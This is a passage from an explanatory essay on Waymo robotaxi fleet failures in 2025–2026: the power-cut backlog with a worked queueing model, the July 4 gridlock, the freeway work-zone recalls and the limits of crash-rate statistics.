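Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, that some lights had failed by noon but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

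Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, an average of almost two per car. This figure counts stops rather than cars, although the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the other 63 or so, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

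The count is a poor measure of how badly the cars blocked traffic. It includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and doesn't measure how long the stops lasted. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote assistants it had per car. SFCTA reports that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

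A car that waits for confirmation at one dark junction may be acting correctly. The trouble began when hundreds of cars followed the same cautious rule on the same evening and their requests overloaded the staff. The waiting cars then added to the congestion. Some of them probably held up other Waymo cars, but the company's filing does not separate those stops from the rest.

Staffing for ordinary days relies on cars needing help at different times. If 100 cars each have an independent 1% chance of needing help in a given ten minutes, the chance that ten or more need it in that period is less than one in ten million. During a power cut, their needs are no longer independent, because the same event affects all of them.

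As a hypothetical example, suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises demand to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait 15 minutes.

Now suppose that waiting cars block others. For every 20 cars in the queue, one more car a minute gets stuck and asks for help. If *B<sub>t</sub>* cars are waiting after *t* minutes, then

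$$B_{t+1}=B_t+10+\frac{B_t}{20}.$$

| Minutes since the outage began | Cars waiting, no blocking | Wait for a new request | Cars waiting, with blocking | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 min | 126 | 6 min |
| 20 | 200 | 10 min | 331 | 17 min |
| 30 | 300 | 15 min | 664 | 33 min |

Blocking also affects whether the queue clears. Suppose the power returns after 30 minutes and ordinary demand falls back to 10 requests a minute. Without blocking, the backlog shrinks by 10 a minute and is gone half an hour later. With blocking, the 664 waiting cars cause another 33 requests a minute. Staff receive 43 and can answer 20, so the queue keeps growing even though every traffic light works. The turning point is 200 waiting cars, which this queue passes in its fifteenth minute. (A real queue would stop growing eventually, if only because the fleet has a limited number of cars.)

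Extra staff would have to start before then to prevent this. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo's director of product management told the city the company can increase remote assistance. Reducing the number of requests may be quicker. If the cars were told about the outage and sent only a quarter of the extra requests, staff would receive 15 requests a minute and no backlog would form.

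Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but it reduces human checking at dark junctions, and an error in the marked area would affect every car inside it.

### When stopping is no longer safe

On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in the Presidio, a park in the north of San Francisco, to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic afterwards (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Closing the bridge had made the congestion worse, and many people lost mobile phone service. Some of the cars ran out of power, apparently after idling in the jam, and had to be towed.

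More than 30 cars blocked the only parking area for the show for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that Waymo's cars had struggled with the crowds before the fireworks began, and later stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Waymo said "several" vehicles were affected and attributed the disruption to extreme congestion. It gave no count of stops or requests, so the causes are less certain than for the power cut.

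One car drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, but that was a single car's error and had little to do with the jam. The empty batteries were a failure shared by several cars. A passenger's description of a long row of Waymos with no other cars among them is some evidence that the cars also obstructed one another. The president of the local firefighters' union had described the same pattern in March, saying that if the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, the others "turn into paperweights".

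A fallback is what a machine does when it cannot continue safely. For a single car on a city street, stopping is usually a good fallback, because a stationary car doesn't hit anything, other drivers can go around it, and a remote assistant soon gets it moving. The simulated car with the rollout filter and the agents with factored shields also relied on safe stops. Those simulations counted only collisions, but on a real street a stopped car also takes up space that someone else may need.

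On a street with two lanes in one direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but two stopped side by side block the street. Every vehicle behind them has to stop, including ambulances and cars whose own software had no difficulty. Each car is in a state that its designers would call safe, but together they create a hazard. This resembles the deadlock between mobile robots, except that people outside the system may be harmed while they wait.

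A stopped car also depends on resources it shares with other cars. It needs a data connection to ask for help and an available remote assistant to provide it. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. When phone networks fail, cars can't reach even the assistants who are available. A car that waits long enough also uses up the charge it needs to leave.

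A fallback for a fleet therefore has to work when many cars use it at the same time. Cars could leave the traffic lane before they stop, and the operator could limit how many enter an area where a crowd is expected. Waymo did some of this during the power cut, when it told cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves. Its later changes dealt mainly with dark traffic lights and would not free cars stuck in a crowd leaving a fireworks show.

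In the letter, the mayor asks for more general requirements. EVwire reports that operators would have to show that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, reroute their service in an emergency and handle unusually heavy demand in tests. They would also have to share live data with local agencies. The mayor has little power to impose any of this, because state agencies regulate driverless cars in California. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including football World Cup matches.

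### Cars in closed freeway lanes

By contrast, the cars that entered freeway work zones in 2026 kept driving where they should not have been. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the work zone. The table combines that report with Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

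| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed corrected software in all driverless cars. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. |
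| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes. |
| 6 November | Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. |

In the best-known case in November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on the 5th, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Only one car made that error, although any car with the same software might repeat it. At the closures, several cars made the same error one after another. No report suggests that one car drew another in or blocked its way, so more remote staff or better spacing would not have solved the underlying problem.

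The software's reliability is hard to judge from these counts, because three cars that make the same mistake at the same cones provide little more information than one. The number of closures that the cars handled correctly is also missing, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Still, the cases in October and November are fairly strong evidence that the June correction, which was meant to improve the recognition of freeway work zones, was incomplete.

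On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety and barred them from all freeways in the state until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas.

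On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall that covers all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy, and the cars stay off freeways until that is ready. This restriction removes a useful service, much as an overcautious safety filter does, but it works even if the software cannot recognise a closure.

Waymo filed another recall that day for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In one collision, a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished installing the fix on 6 November. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) had covered a fault that could make cars on faster roads slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Federal investigators are also examining a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

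### What a crash rate counts

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash far less often than human drivers. The company's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault, and compares the total with what human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles through March, the cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers and 82% fewer airbag deployments.

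Independent research supports this result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the kind of crash that people usually report to the police. The same study found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), although the advantage varied between cities. The human average includes people who drive drunk or tired, so it is a fair comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less informative about how the cars compare with a careful driver. IIHS also judged that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

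The figures are weaker evidence about fatal crashes, because these are rare. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 over 271 million miles, but would have none about 7% of the time. Quartz also points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

For a fleet with shared software, the average crash rate has two further limits. The miles come from many software versions, and the next release may contain an error that none of the earlier ones had. The rate is also the same whether 19 crashes are spread over a year or all happen on one foggy afternoon. Such a cluster is more plausible with identical software than with human drivers, and the city's hospitals would have to treat all the injured at once.

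A crash rate also leaves out harm that occurs without a crash. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November involved a collision, and neither did the ambulance's 40-minute wait, so they don't affect the rate. To find such failures, regulators need to know how many cars stopped in the same area at the same time, and for how long. California already collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports. It voluntarily released the total for the December power cut.
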